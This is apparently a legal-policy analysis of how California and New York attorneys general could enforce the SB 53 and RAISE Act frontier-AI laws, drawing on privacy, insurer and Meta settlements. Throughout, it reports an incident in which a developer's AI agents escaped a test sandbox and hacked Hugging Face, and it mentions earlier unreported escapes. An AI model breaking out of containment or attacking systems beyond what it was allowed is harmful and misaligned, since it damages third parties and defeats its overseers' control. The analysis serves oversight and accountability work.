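Deception about data can also be expensive without lost wages. Google agreed in 2023 to pay California $93 million over its location tracking, about seven times General Motors' penalty. Blackbaud, a software company, paid $6.75 million in 2024 after poor security led to a data breach. (The largest recoveries come from joint cases, such as the proposed settlement with 51 attorneys general in the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026).)

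A case about a late SB 53 report would look more like the cases over missing opt-outs, with a clear duty, little measurable loss and a modest payment. A case about false safety claims could bring a larger payment if the office added a UCL claim. It has often combined laws this way, and the Healthline, Jam City, General Motors and Lyft settlements all resolved claims under both the CCPA and the UCL. In Healthline, the UCL claim covered a banner that supposedly let readers turn off tracking cookies but left them running. An attorney general could likewise use SB 53 against a developer's missing report and the UCL against its misleading advertisement.

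### What investigators could check from outside

Six of the nine cases (Sephora, Healthline, Sling TV, Jam City, Disney and Lyft) depended mainly on something an investigator could discover by using the company's website or app. Someone with three devices and all three of Disney's streaming services had to opt out nine times and then fill in a web form, according to Mondaq. Even then, some television apps kept sending data to advertising companies. Sling TV made logged-in customers type out their name, address, email and phone number, which it already had.

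The office's unpublished cases followed the same pattern. Holland & Knight (2022) counted 13 anonymous examples that the office released with the Sephora settlement, and 10 involved a failure to let people opt out properly. Opt-out failures are among the easiest CCPA breaches to find, and an office that looks for broken links will mostly find those, so the count does not prove that opt-out failures are the most common or harmful breaches.

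The cases against General Motors and DoorDash depended on transactions that consumers could not see. DoorDash passed customers' details to marketing cooperatives, groups of businesses that exchange data for advertising, and the California Attorney General's Office alleged that the company's privacy policy did not disclose this. Tilting Point's conduct was partly visible. A parent could notice that its SpongeBob game had never asked for consent, but could not see where the child's data went.

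The General Motors case is the closest of the nine to a breach of a frontier AI framework. The company said in its privacy policy that it did not sell driving or location data, and its internal compliance program required it to tell customers how it would use their information, but it sold the data anyway. The office alleged that the policy was false and noted that the company had broken its own program. An AI developer that publishes a safety framework and then skips the promised tests would be in much the same position.

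CalPrivacy had been investigating carmakers since 2023, and the attorney general's investigation began after *The New York Times* reported in 2024 that carmakers were sharing driving data with insurers, so the office did not uncover the sales by reading the privacy policy. The office's case against Illuminate Education, a school software company, also followed an outside event. In December 2021, a hacker used a former employee's login to steal data about millions of students. Investigators then found that Illuminate had not monitored suspicious logins, although its privacy policy claimed that its measures would "meet or exceed" legal requirements. Illuminate agreed in November 2025 to pay California $3.25 million, almost four years after the break-in.

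SB 53's public duties resemble the CCPA's opt-out duties in that anyone can check whether a developer has published a framework or released a new model without a transparency report. Its confidential duties are harder to police because the public can't see when a developer fails to report an incident to Cal OES. If the Attorney General's office works as it has under the CCPA, it will find missing public documents on its own but depend on a journalist, a whistleblower or a visible accident to discover breaches of the confidential duties.

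### How far the comparison holds

Some of the same staff are likely to enforce both SB 53 and California's privacy law, because the Department of Justice planned to put its SB 53 staff in the Consumer Protection Section, and its privacy cases also rely on consumer-protection law. *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, 2025) reports that Bonta also announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". The methods used in the privacy cases, such as writing to a whole industry and comparing companies' promises with their products, would suit SB 53 well.

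The biggest difference between the CCPA and SB 53 is the number of companies covered. The CCPA covers many thousands, because it reaches for-profit businesses in California with more than $25 million in revenue and smaller ones that trade heavily in personal data. The attorney general's office had to search for violators among all of them, but it can watch each of the few large AI developers individually. The yearly rate of CCPA settlements per business is therefore a poor basis for predicting SB 53 cases. With only nine public settlements, that rate would imply no SB 53 cases for decades.

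The privacy cases give some reason to doubt that a small group of wealthy companies would make fewer obvious mistakes, even though each can afford lawyers to check a list of ten required topics. Disney had ample money for legal advice, but its opt-out still failed on some of its own television apps, a failure it blamed partly on technical limits and outside vendors. A frontier developer could make a similar mistake if its lawyers write the framework while its engineers release models on a different schedule.

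Public alarm could shorten the timetable. No CCPA settlement followed an event as frightening as the cyberattack by AI agents that led Bonta to sue OpenAI. Going by the date in Boone (2026), *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, he sued less than four months after the company announced the attack. That is faster than any known interval in the table, even allowing for the difference between filing a suit and settling one. The suit shows that the office can move quickly when the public is frightened, but because Bonta sued under general law, it doesn't show that the office will use SB 53 in such cases. The privacy record is a better guide to routine violations, such as an incomplete framework or a missing quarterly summary.

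For those routine cases, the attorney general will have less help than under the CCPA, because only the attorney general can seek SB 53's penalties. Four district attorneys and CalPrivacy worked on the General Motors privacy case, and the Los Angeles city attorney joined the one against Tilting Point. CalPrivacy also brings its own cases. Law360's *FedEx Hit With $3M Calif. Privacy Fine Over Ad Tracking* reports that FedEx agreed to settle one of them for nearly $3 million.

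The attorney general's office announced three CCPA settlements in the four and a half years before CalPrivacy's first actions, and at least six in the two years since. The increase may be due more to the office's growing experience than to CalPrivacy's arrival as a second enforcer. If CalPrivacy's arrival did matter, the slower early years are the better guide to enforcement of SB 53.

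## New York's technology enforcement record

Most of New York's technology cases rest on broad business statutes rather than a privacy law like California's. The state's attorneys general have used those statutes against video platforms, ride-hailing companies and insurers. They can also use the statutes against AI developers, because the RAISE Act preserves remedies under existing law. The insurer cases are the closest precedent, since the attorney general handled most of them jointly with the Department of Financial Services (DFS), whose new office will receive developers' reports.

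### The statutes New York already uses

| Law | What the attorney general must prove | What a court can order |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Law section 63(12) | Repeated or persistent fraud or illegality in business | An end to the conduct, restitution and damages |
| General Business Law section 349, deception | A business practice likely to mislead people about something important | An end to the practice, restitution, and up to $5,000 per violation |
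| Section 349, unfair or abusive practices (since 17 February 2026) | Substantial injury that people could not reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh; or, for example, taking unreasonable advantage of people's ignorance or trust | The same |
| General Business Law section 899-bb | Failure to protect New Yorkers' private information with reasonable safeguards | An end to the failure, and up to $5,000 per violation |

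Section 63(12) is the broadest. *Trump's NY Civil Fraud Trial Spotlights Long-Criticized Law* (Kelley and Ahn, 2024) recounts that a New York State Bar Association committee objected to the original bill as "drawn in too loose a manner" because it left fraud undefined. Legislators added a definition in 1965, but it is broad, covering concealment and false promises as well as schemes to defraud. Courts do not require proof that the company meant to deceive anyone.

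Section 63(12) bans repeated illegal acts, which could include violations of the RAISE Act. If a developer withholds several internal-use summaries, the attorney general could bring a section 63(12) claim alongside the RAISE claim and ask for a court order as well as a penalty. Even one misleading announcement might be enough, because section 63(12) treats conduct that affects more than one person as repeated. New York's attorney general has six years to sue under section 63(12), while California's probably has one year to seek SB 53 penalties.

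The state's power to take a company's profits under the section is less certain. An appeals court threw out that remedy in *People v. Trump*, but two of the five judges joined that result only so that the parties could appeal, according to the New York Appellate Digest (2025). Both sides appealed, as the caption of the New York Court of Appeals' *People etc. by Letitia James, etc. v Donald J. Trump* (2026) shows. The outcome matters for AI cases because a developer could also profit from a false safety claim without causing anyone a provable loss.

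A false safety claim could violate both section 349 and the RAISE Act. Section 349 has no good-faith exception, and a court might count each misled customer as a separate violation. The New York State Senate's *Civil penalty* (2023) gives a maximum of $5,000 per violation, so misleading 1,000 customers could cost $5 million. The RAISE Act caps the penalty for a first false statement at $1 million.

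Section 349 also gives companies some protection. According to the New York State Senate's *Deceptive acts and practices unlawful* (2025), the attorney general must normally send a company a certified letter before suing and give it five business days to reply. A company has a complete defense if its conduct is subject to federal rules and complies with them. To use that defense, a developer would have to name a federal rule that covers its conduct.

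The FAIR Business Practices Act, which Governor Hochul signed in December 2025, added unfair and abusive practices to section 349. The ban on unfair practices could be especially useful against AI developers because it covers likely injuries as well as actual ones, and injuries to people who are not the company's customers. If a developer's agents broke into a New York company's servers during a test, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, the attorney general could argue that careless testing caused a substantial injury that the victim could not reasonably avoid. The developer would reply that the benefits of testing outweigh the harm, and the state could answer that a better sandbox would have preserved those benefits. In California, Bonta first has to establish which test of unfairness applies.

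Law firms have overstated the new act's limits. Gibson Dunn's *New York Attorney General Enforcement and Policy Update* (2026) treats the act as keeping the courts' older rule that a practice must be aimed at consumers, but the statute exempts the attorney general from that rule. Venable's *New York Broadens Attorney General Authority and Embraces Enforcement-Driven Regulation* presents the power to sue out-of-state companies as something the attorney general will argue for, but the statute expressly allows such suits if the company does business in New York. A San Francisco developer that sells subscriptions in New York would therefore struggle to object to a suit on either ground.

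A company that violates the data-security law, section 899-bb, also violates section 349, according to the text published by the New York State Senate. But the data-security law will apply to fewer AI cases because it protects only personal information. A theft of model weights would fall outside it unless the thieves also took customers' records. After an attack like the one on Hugging Face, the law would apply more naturally to the company that stored the stolen data than to the developer whose agents took it.

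### Cases against technology platforms

New York's largest technology recovery of recent years came from Uber and Lyft. On 2 November 2023, Uber agreed to pay $290 million and Lyft $38 million, after the attorney general's office found that they had deducted taxes and fees from drivers' pay that passengers should have paid. The money went to drivers as restitution, and because Uber's deductions ran from 2014 to 2017, some had waited nine years. Both companies also agreed to provide sick pay and minimum earnings. DoorDash's $16.75 million settlement in 2025, which Gibson Dunn lists among the year's notable cases, also concerned workers' pay.

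Privacy cases have produced less money for the state. On 4 September 2019, about 17 months after advocacy groups complained to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Google and its subsidiary YouTube agreed to pay $170 million for collecting data about children without their parents' consent. The FTC, the national consumer-protection agency, received $136 million and New York received $34 million. YouTube had advertised its popularity with children to toy companies while telling another company that it had no users under 13. An AI developer would expose itself to a similar case if it described a model as highly autonomous to customers but as barely autonomous in its transparency report.

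Attorney General Letitia James's office wrote to the video-calling company Zoom on 30 March 2020, when the pandemic had made it essential to schools and businesses, and announced an agreement less than six weeks later, on 7 May. Zoom promised to improve its security and privacy controls but paid no penalty. A developer whose framework is found incomplete in early 2027 might get similar treatment, since it could fix the document quickly and James would have a result to announce.

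Cases over the design of social media have moved more slowly. New York joined other states in suing Meta in October 2023, alleging that its platforms harmed young users. Three years later, Meta proposed a $17 billion settlement with 51 attorneys general. In October 2024, James sued TikTok in state court over features that allegedly keep children using the app compulsively. Her office won an early ruling in 2025, and Gibson Dunn listed the case as ongoing in April 2026. These suits depend on proving that a product's design is harmful, which is much harder than proving that a report is missing.

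### The ExxonMobil defeat

The office's loss to ExxonMobil is a warning about the kind of evidence an AI case might depend on. In 2015, investigators began examining the company's statements on climate change, and in October 2018 the state sued under section 63(12) and the Martin Act, New York's securities-fraud law. It alleged that ExxonMobil told investors it planned projects using one estimate of the future cost of carbon regulation, but used lower figures internally.

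On 10 December 2019, after a trial, Justice Barry Ostrager ruled for the company on every claim, so the state won no penalty after four years of work. Both laws required the state to prove that the statements were materially misleading, but not to prove intent. Ostrager found that the statements would not have misled a reasonable investor.

A claim that a developer misled the public about its safety tests would raise much the same question. A gap between a system card and an internal spreadsheet would not be enough if the developer could show that the gap made no difference to a reasonable reader. However, the RAISE Act gives the attorney general an option that the office lacked against ExxonMobil. If a developer uses a weaker threshold than it promised in its framework, the state can sue over the broken promise without proving that the developer misled anyone.

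### The car insurance cases

The insurer cases involved online quoting tools. When someone entered a name and date of birth, the tool filled in other fields, such as a driver's license number, with data the insurer had bought from brokers. Hackers entered other people's details, collected the license numbers and used some of them to claim unemployment benefits during the pandemic.

The New York State Department of Financial Services (DFS) was well placed to see the pattern because it supervises insurers in New York, and its cybersecurity regulation requires them to test their systems, control access and report attacks. In February and March 2021 it sent two letters warning every company it regulates about the hackers, according to its *Superintendent Harris Secures More Than $19 Million From Auto Insurance Companies* (2025).

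GEICO and Travelers settled on 25 November 2024. After attacks that began in November 2020, GEICO fixed its public website, but the hackers moved on to a tool for its agents. *NYDFS settles with insurance companies over failures in their cybersecurity programs* (Pepper and Gambino, 2024) reports that GEICO discovered this weakness only when a hacker tried to extort money from it. GEICO's latest risk assessment had been a limited test in 2018. Travelers took more than seven months to notice that someone was using stolen passwords to enter its agents' portal.

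Each agency applied its own law to these facts. DataGuidance's *AG and NYDFS secure $11.3M from two insurance companies over data breaches* reports that the attorney general cited sections 899-bb and 63(12) and that DFS cited breaches of the cybersecurity regulation. The attorney general found that the hackers had reached about 135,000 New York license numbers through GEICO, while DFS put the number of affected residents at about 116,000.

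GEICO paid $9.75 million and Travelers paid $1.55 million, according to Insurance Journal's *New York Fines GEICO $9.75M, Travelers $1.5M Over Auto Insurance Cyber Breaches* (2024). The attorney general's share of the $11.3 million total was $5.1 million, according to Insurance Journal's *Auto Insurer Root to Pay New York $975K Over Data Breach* (2025). That leaves $6.2 million for DFS.

Eight more insurers settled on 14 October 2025. The agencies published separate statements that day, and the table combines the DFS figures with those in the New York Attorney General's *Attorney General James Secures $14.2 Million From Car Insurance Companies* (2025).

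| Insurer | New Yorkers affected (approx.) | Paid to attorney general | Paid to DFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Family and Midvale | 200,000 | $2.8 million | $2 million (Midvale only) |
| Farmers | 45,000 | $1.3 million | $2.775 million |
| Hagerty | 66,000 | $1.3 million | $1.85 million |
| The Hartford | 30,000 | $815,000 | $3 million |
| Infinity | 245,000 | $2 million | $2.25 million |
| Liberty Mutual | 50,000 | $2 million | $2.7 million |
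| Metromile | 90,000 | $2 million | $2.05 million |
| State Auto | 100,000 | $2 million | $2.5 million |
| Total | 826,000 | $14.2 million | $19.1 million |

DFS collected 57% of this money, close to its 55% share from GEICO and Travelers, but the split varied by company. The Hartford exposed the fewest people and paid the attorney general the least, yet it paid DFS the most. DFS may have given more weight to a company's size, since its three largest penalties fell on The Hartford, Farmers and Liberty Mutual, which are among the country's biggest insurers. The attorney general's amounts follow the number of victims a little more closely, though Infinity paid the same as Liberty Mutual after exposing nearly five times as many people.

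None of these sums came close to the legal maximum. If a court had counted one violation for each of the 826,000 people, the maximum under section 899-bb would have been about $4.1 billion, but the attorney general accepted about $17 per person.

The two agencies also required different changes. DFS required each of the eight to review where customers' private data was accessible, and had told GEICO to assess its risks and hire people to try to break into its systems. The attorney general required a lasting security program, including an inventory of private data and a system that raises alerts about suspicious activity. A RAISE settlement could divide the work similarly, with the DFS office reviewing how a developer reports incidents and the attorney general requiring the developer to follow its own framework.

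The attorney general could also act without DFS. Root did not sell insurance in New York, so it was outside DFS's usual jurisdiction, but it paid the attorney general $975,000 for exposing the data of about 45,000 New Yorkers. Another insurer, Noblr, paid $500,000. That brought the office's total to $20.79 million from twelve companies, although its October statement gives the number as ten. Allstate did not settle, and James sued it in March 2025 over the exposure of more than 165,000 people's data.

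Technical staff worked on these cases alongside the lawyers. For the October settlements, the attorney general's office credited a data security analyst, a technology analyst, a data analyst and a data scientist. The first two belonged to the Bureau of Internet and Technology, which will work closely with James's new AI unit. They had to understand web traffic and login systems. That knowledge would help in a case about an escaped AI agent, but less in one about the quality of a biological-weapons test.

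### What this suggests about the first RAISE cases

The insurer cases took years to settle. GEICO's ended four years after the first attack, and Root's ended more than four years after the company discovered its breach. The eight insurers settled 56 months after DFS's first warning letter. In *New York DFS Reaches Settlements with 8 Auto Insurance Companies*, The Hartford told PYMNTS that it had fixed its problems in 2021. If a RAISE case about a serious incident in 2027 took as long, it would end in 2031, when the model would be obsolete. The pandemic and the number of companies probably slowed the insurer cases, so a case against one developer could move faster.

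DFS was also slow to start enforcing its cybersecurity regulation. The regulation took effect in March 2017, and the agency brought its first charges under it in July 2020. It had settled with 12 companies by November 2024 and with 27 by October 2025. New York may likewise bring few RAISE cases in the first years and more once its staff have experience.

The first RAISE penalty could easily come from DFS alone. Its office needs little evidence beyond its own list of registered companies to fine an unregistered developer. The next most likely subject is a late incident report, because DFS already enforces similar deadlines. Its cybersecurity regulation gives companies 72 hours to report, the same period as the RAISE Act, and DFS found that Farmers and Infinity had reported their attacks late.

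DFS penalized the insurers itself under its own regulation, but under the RAISE Act, only the attorney general can seek a penalty for a late report. If DFS concludes that a developer hid an incident, it has to persuade the attorney general's office to sue or negotiate. An attorney general who is busy with other cases could leave the violation unpunished.

DFS also has less influence over developers than over insurers. Insurers need its permission to sell policies in New York, so they have a strong reason to settle and stay on good terms with it. Developers have to register but do not need a license, and DFS cannot stop them from releasing a model.

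The warning letters are a more promising precedent. Because DFS received reports from many insurers, it could recognize an industry-wide attack and tell other insurers what to look for. GEICO and Travelers looked worse because they left weaknesses open after DFS warned them. If several developers report that AI agents have escaped through the same kind of software, the DFS office could alert every registered company. A developer that then suffered the same escape would struggle to call it unforeseeable, and the attorney general could ask for a higher penalty.

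Early RAISE penalties may be similar in size to the insurers' payments. Each of the eight insurers paid the attorney general between $815,000 and $2.8 million, and a developer that commits two RAISE violations could owe up to $4 million. But the insurers exposed the personal data of tens of thousands of people at a time, so the state could negotiate with an enormous theoretical maximum penalty behind it. It would not have that advantage over a developer that only failed to file RAISE reports, though a section 349 claim could provide it if the developer also misled its customers.

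The legal standard also differs. DFS could cite rules that require specific precautions, such as annual penetration tests, while the attorney general will have to rely mostly on developers' own promises under the RAISE Act. The closest parallel among the insurers is The Hartford, which had written security policies but, according to the attorney general, did not implement them effectively.

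## How cases are likely to be settled

Cases under SB 53 and the RAISE Act will probably end in settlements. All nine of California's public CCPA cases did, and New York settled with twelve car insurers and sued only one. A settlement spares both sides the cost and risk of a trial, and the company avoids a ruling that it broke the law. How much the state gains depends partly on the settlement's legal form, which determines what happens if the company breaks its promises.

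### The five main forms

| Form | Who signs | Does a court approve it? | Is it public? | Does the company admit fault? | If the company breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter and voluntary correction | Attorney general's office only | No | Only if someone releases it | No | The state can investigate or sue over the original conduct |
| Assurance of discontinuance (New York) | Company and attorney general | No | Usually | Usually not | The state must sue, but starts with an advantage |
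| Stipulated judgment (California) | Both sides, then a judge | Yes | Yes | Usually not | The court can punish the company |
| Memorandum of understanding | Both sides | No | Only if someone releases it | Usually not | The state can sue to enforce the agreement |
| Judgment with an outside monitor | Both sides, then a judge | Yes | Yes, though the monitor's full reports may not be | Usually not | The court can punish the company, and the monitor helps find the breach |

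A cease-and-desist letter is an attorney general's cheapest option. In 2025, New York's attorney general sent letters that effectively shut down 26 alleged online "sweepstakes casinos", according to Gibson Dunn. A letter about a missing transparency report could work just as well, because the developer can publish the report within days.

Stopping a developer's research by letter is harder. On 3 August 2026, 15 Republican attorneys general wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the Hugging Face attack. They warned him to preserve evidence (Mack, 2026, *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*). They also asked OpenAI to stop tests that prompt models to attempt advanced, complex attacks until it showed it could control them (The Next Web, *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*). Alabama then served a subpoena with 16 requests, six of them copied almost word for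 word from the letter. A developer breaks no law by ignoring such a letter, but it will struggle to claim later that it wasn't warned.

Executive Law section 63(15) lets New York's attorney general accept a company's promise to stop a practice, called an assurance of discontinuance, instead of suing. If the company breaks the promise, the state still has to sue, but evidence of the breach counts as prima facie proof that the company violated the underlying law, so the state wins on that point unless the company rebuts it. Equinox, a gym chain, gave an assurance in 2025, when the office was pursuing businesses over subscriptions that were hard to cancel. The office's settlements with gym operators that year required refunds, penalties and policy changes.

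A developer that gave an assurance over one skipped safety test, then skipped another, would face a similar disadvantage in court. It is less clear whether the second lapse would expose it to the RAISE Act's $3 million ceiling for a "subsequent" violation. If that ceiling applies only after a court has found an earlier violation, an assurance would not count, because it involves no such finding. The attorney general could avoid this dispute by requiring the developer to agree in the assurance that any later violation will be treated as "subsequent".

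In California, the attorney general usually files a complaint with a judgment that both sides have already negotiated. The judgment becomes a court order once a judge signs it. Sephora's 2022 judgment required the retailer to honor customers' opt-out signals and to report to the attorney general on its efforts. If Sephora had stopped honoring the signals, the state could have returned to court to enforce the order without proving its original case. An intentional breach of a UCL injunction can cost up to $6,000 per violation, and each day of a continuing breach is a separate violation. A 90-day breach could cost up to $540,000, which is less than SB 53's maximum for one violation. The judge can also hold the company in contempt.

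### What OpenAI promised in 2025

OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to oppose its plan to restructure as a for-profit business under a nonprofit's control. California supervises the nonprofit's charitable assets, and OpenAI incorporated the nonprofit in Delaware. In September 2025, after the deaths of several young ChatGPT users, both attorneys general told OpenAI's board that they would require and enforce safe deployment (MLex's *OpenAI warned over safety by California, Delaware AGs* (2025)). The agreement followed less than eight weeks later, although the two offices had been reviewing the plan for more than a year.

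A senior lawyer from each side signed the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) on 27 October. The state did not accuse OpenAI of breaking any law, and no court approved the agreement. Its main safety terms are:

- On safety and security, directors of the for-profit business must consider only OpenAI's mission and not stockholders' financial interests.
- The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
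- The for-profit business must sign a contract giving the committee an effective right of approval over its safety decisions, and OpenAI must send the attorney general a copy.
- The committee's chair cannot be a director of the for-profit business but can attend all its board meetings.
- Senior managers must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and the business must publish a yearly report on its progress toward the mission.

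The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists nearly the same commitments. Attorney General Kathy Jennings made them a condition of her Statement of No Objection, a formal decision not to oppose the recapitalization.

These terms determine who makes safety decisions but not what tests a model must pass. The committee may halt a release, but OpenAI does not breach the memorandum if the committee never does so. OpenAI also did not have to notify Attorney General Bonta before it published a weaker safety framework for SB 53 in May 2026, because the notice requirements cover changes to its ownership, its mission and the committee's authority, but not its safety rules. The state can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense to review major corporate changes, but not to test models.

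The memorandum sends disputes to the San Francisco Superior Court and lasts until both sides agree in writing to end it. It does not set a penalty for a breach, so Bonta would probably ask a judge to order OpenAI to comply.

Testimony from May 2026 gives some evidence of how the terms have worked. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, said the committee had formally requested two delays to model releases and had caused others by asking for more information, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring. This shows that the committee uses its power, but not that the memorandum made a difference, because the nonprofit's board had already defined the committee's authority in September 2024 and the quoted testimony does not date the delays.

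OpenAI also had to add a second director who serves only on the nonprofit's board. It appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano on 9 September, about six weeks before the deadline, though *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the agreement's first year, calls this the bare minimum. The other nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors also sit on the for-profit board.

OpenAI said the committee would oversee its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, but the public does not know whether anyone told the committee about the earlier escapes. The coalition Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had staff dedicated to overseeing the business, and the committee's members are part-time directors. The coalition therefore rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the rule that directors consider only the mission. The attack is weak evidence for that rating, because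 directors who cared only about safety could still have failed to notice a flawed sandbox. To prove a breach, the state would need board minutes or messages showing that money influenced a safety decision.

Both attorneys general have since turned to their ordinary powers. Baker (2026) reported on 2 November, in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, that Delaware had served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena. Two weeks later, Bonta filed a lawsuit that named the nonprofit as a defendant, but the caption of his complaint does not cite the memorandum. The memorandum did not prevent the suit because both sides had reserved their rights in any other litigation.

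### Meta's judgment and its outside auditor

The states' August 2026 settlement with Meta gives them far more control over the company's conduct. The parties reached it in the second week of a test trial involving four states, according to Calvert (2026), *Unpacking Meta’s Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*. Bonta's office announced it as a proposal that needed court approval. The judge signed it the day the parties filed it, PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* reports. Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing, according to Bansal and Hendrix (2026), *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*.

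An independent auditor will check whether Meta complies. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) says the auditor can examine relevant data, systems and records and speak to staff, but cannot see legally privileged material. The auditor reports to a committee of attorneys general from both parties and publishes summaries.

An auditor with similar powers could have learned much more about the Hugging Face attack than METR and Redwood Research did under OpenAI's restrictions. The exception for privileged material would still be a problem if a developer had its lawyers commission every incident review. A settlement could require the developer to give the auditor a separate factual account of each incident.

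Some of Meta's duties are also easy to measure. For example, it must respond within six hours to 90% of teenagers' reports of potentially harmful content made through a new reporting tool. An auditor can check this from timestamps, without judging whether Meta acted "appropriately".

### Terms for a frontier developer

Older privacy settlements contain most of the other terms an AI settlement would need. The Federal Trade Commission's 2019 order against Facebook is especially useful because it covers new products as well as past misconduct. The right-hand column of the table shows how a state could adapt these terms.

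| Existing term | Possible version for a frontier developer |
|---|---|
| Meta must respond to 90% of certain reports within six hours | Run a fixed list of hacking tests on every frontier model, with at least 60 attempts at each task |
| Facebook must review the privacy risks of a new product before launch | Let an outside evaluator test each new model before release or large-scale internal use |
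| An outside assessor must examine Facebook's privacy program every two years | Have an outside evaluator check compliance with the safety framework every six months |
| Facebook must report a breach affecting at least 500 users within 30 days | Report any agent's unauthorized internet access within 72 hours, even if nobody is hurt |
| Facebook's chief executive must certify compliance every quarter | Have the chief executive and head of safety certify compliance every quarter |
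| Sephora must report to the state on how it handles opt-outs | Send the attorney general all failed safety tests and any exceptions that managers approved |

Sixty attempts would have a better than 95% chance of revealing an ability that works, on average, only once in 20 tries.

Outside testing would also close a gap in OpenAI's legal framework. According to Not For Private Gain, this framework says only that OpenAI "may solicit" outside input, whereas the voluntary Preparedness Framework provides for outside evaluations. A settlement could make those evaluations compulsory and let the state approve the evaluator.

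Faster notice might have made a difference in 2026. Under a 72-hour rule, California could have learned of the activity that OpenAI staff noticed in late May, whether or not that activity met SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident. That would have been roughly six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

The settlement should assign certification to a job rather than a named person. OpenAI's head of safety systems announced his departure days before the attack, and a duty assigned to him by name would have required a new agreement. The settlement should also require the developer to keep complete test logs and the saved versions of each model, because neither AI law clearly does.

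### Testing that the statute does not require

A settlement can require outside testing even though neither AI law does. In *Local No. 93 v. City of Cleveland* (1986), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a judge may approve an agreed judgment that goes further than the court could have ordered after a trial. The agreement must resolve a real dispute within the court's jurisdiction, stay within the general scope of the case, and advance the purpose of the law the case is based on, and it cannot require anything unlawful. State courts do not have to follow that decision when approving their own judgments, but its reasoning fits SB 53 well because outside tests would help show whether a developer's safety claims are true.

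California's legislators deliberately removed the independent audit requirement from SB 53, so a critic could object that an attorney general should not restore it through a settlement. That objection is fair when an office makes every defendant accept the same new rule, but less persuasive when a single company agrees to audits to end a lawsuit, because the legislators did not forbid audits.

The bigger obstacle is the attorney general's limited bargaining power. A developer that faces at most $1 million for a missing report might rather pay than let outsiders delay its next model. OpenAI made its 2025 promises because it needed the attorneys general's cooperation, and Meta settled during a trial over much larger claims. An attorney general who wants outside testing will probably need a UCL or nuisance claim as well.

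OpenAI may be easier to persuade than most companies. After the Hugging Face attack, it asked Governor Newsom to add independent audits to SB 53, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. It also told the Associated Press it wanted to work with Bonta's office on industry-wide safety standards (Boone). But it may still refuse to be the only company audited.

Meta's settlement partly addresses that problem. It sets a default limit of two hours a day for teenagers, which falls to one hour if other platforms accept similar terms. In *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026), Meta urged TikTok and YouTube to join, arguing that teenagers move to another app when one restricts them. An AI settlement could similarly require two weeks of outside testing before a release, rising to six weeks if the developer's main rivals agree to the same.

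### Long orders and fast-changing models

Federal privacy orders commonly last 20 years. Meta's settlement includes obligations that last 10 years, according to ComplexDiscovery's *The Meta settlement built an age-assurance architecture*. A 20-year order over a model released in 2026 would still apply in 2046, when the hacking tests listed in the order would almost certainly be useless.

Even a developer's own rules can become outdated quickly. Not For Private Gain found that by September 2026, OpenAI had not updated its Preparedness Framework for 17 months, despite promising to review it at least once a year. OpenAI also said in the framework that it would update the document before any model reached the "Critical" level, but it rated Astra "Critical" for hacking ability without having specified the safeguards.

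A long order still has value when its terms don't depend on current technology. In 2019, Facebook paid $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated its first federal privacy order, which dated from 2012. Duties to keep records, report escapes and tell the truth could reasonably last ten years or more. The list of tests should expire after a year or so unless the evaluator renews or replaces it, with a judge deciding any dispute. California courts can already change a final injunction when the facts or the law have materially changed, but asking a judge to approve every new test would be slow.

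### What settlements leave undecided

A settlement binds only the parties that agree to it, and a judge who approves one usually does not decide what the law means. If California settles its first ten SB 53 cases, developers may still not know when a model is "substantially modified" or whether each day of a violation counts as a separate violation. They would know from the complaints how the attorney general interprets the law on these points, but a court could disagree.

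This problem is more serious for SB 53 than it was for the Meta case. EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) points out that thousands of similar lawsuits by individuals and school districts continue, so courts can still rule on many of the same questions. But no private plaintiff can seek SB 53's penalty, so a court may never interpret the penalty clause unless an attorney general pursues a case to a ruling.

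The state also gives up claims when it settles. According to ComplexDiscovery, the attorneys general released child-privacy claims over data Meta needs for a model that detects users under 13. In an AI case, a broad release could cover incidents the state knows almost nothing about. Bonta alleges that OpenAI withheld details of some incidents. He could therefore limit any release to incidents OpenAI has fully described, and have the release lapse if those descriptions prove false.

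An attorney general who sues before negotiating can get some legal guidance without going to trial. If OpenAI asks the San Francisco court to dismiss Bonta's nuisance claim, the judge will have to decide whether nuisance law can apply to testing an AI model. Other developers would learn from the ruling even if OpenAI settled soon afterward.

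## How elected attorneys general choose cases

Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires an attorney general to sue, even over a clear violation. This freedom to choose which violations to pursue, called enforcement discretion, matters more under these laws than under most consumer laws because private parties cannot bring the cases that the attorney general declines.

California's constitution makes the attorney general responsible for seeing that state laws are "uniformly and adequately enforced", but it does not specify which offenders to pursue. Judges can order an official to do something that involves no choice, such as releasing a record that the public is entitled to see, but they rarely order one to file a lawsuit, because that decision depends on the evidence, the cost and what else the staff could be doing. The U.S. Supreme Court gave similar reasons in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985),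 when it refused to make the Food and Drug Administration act against the drugs used in executions. The ruling concerned a federal agency and does not bind state courts, but its reasoning applies just as well to a state office with eight positions for SB 53.

### Telling priorities from politics

A small office cannot pursue every violation. It can reasonably put a concealed loss of control over a model ahead of a summary filed a week late, or prefer a case that would settle an unclear point of law, but it cannot legitimately spare the attorney general's donors or punish critics.

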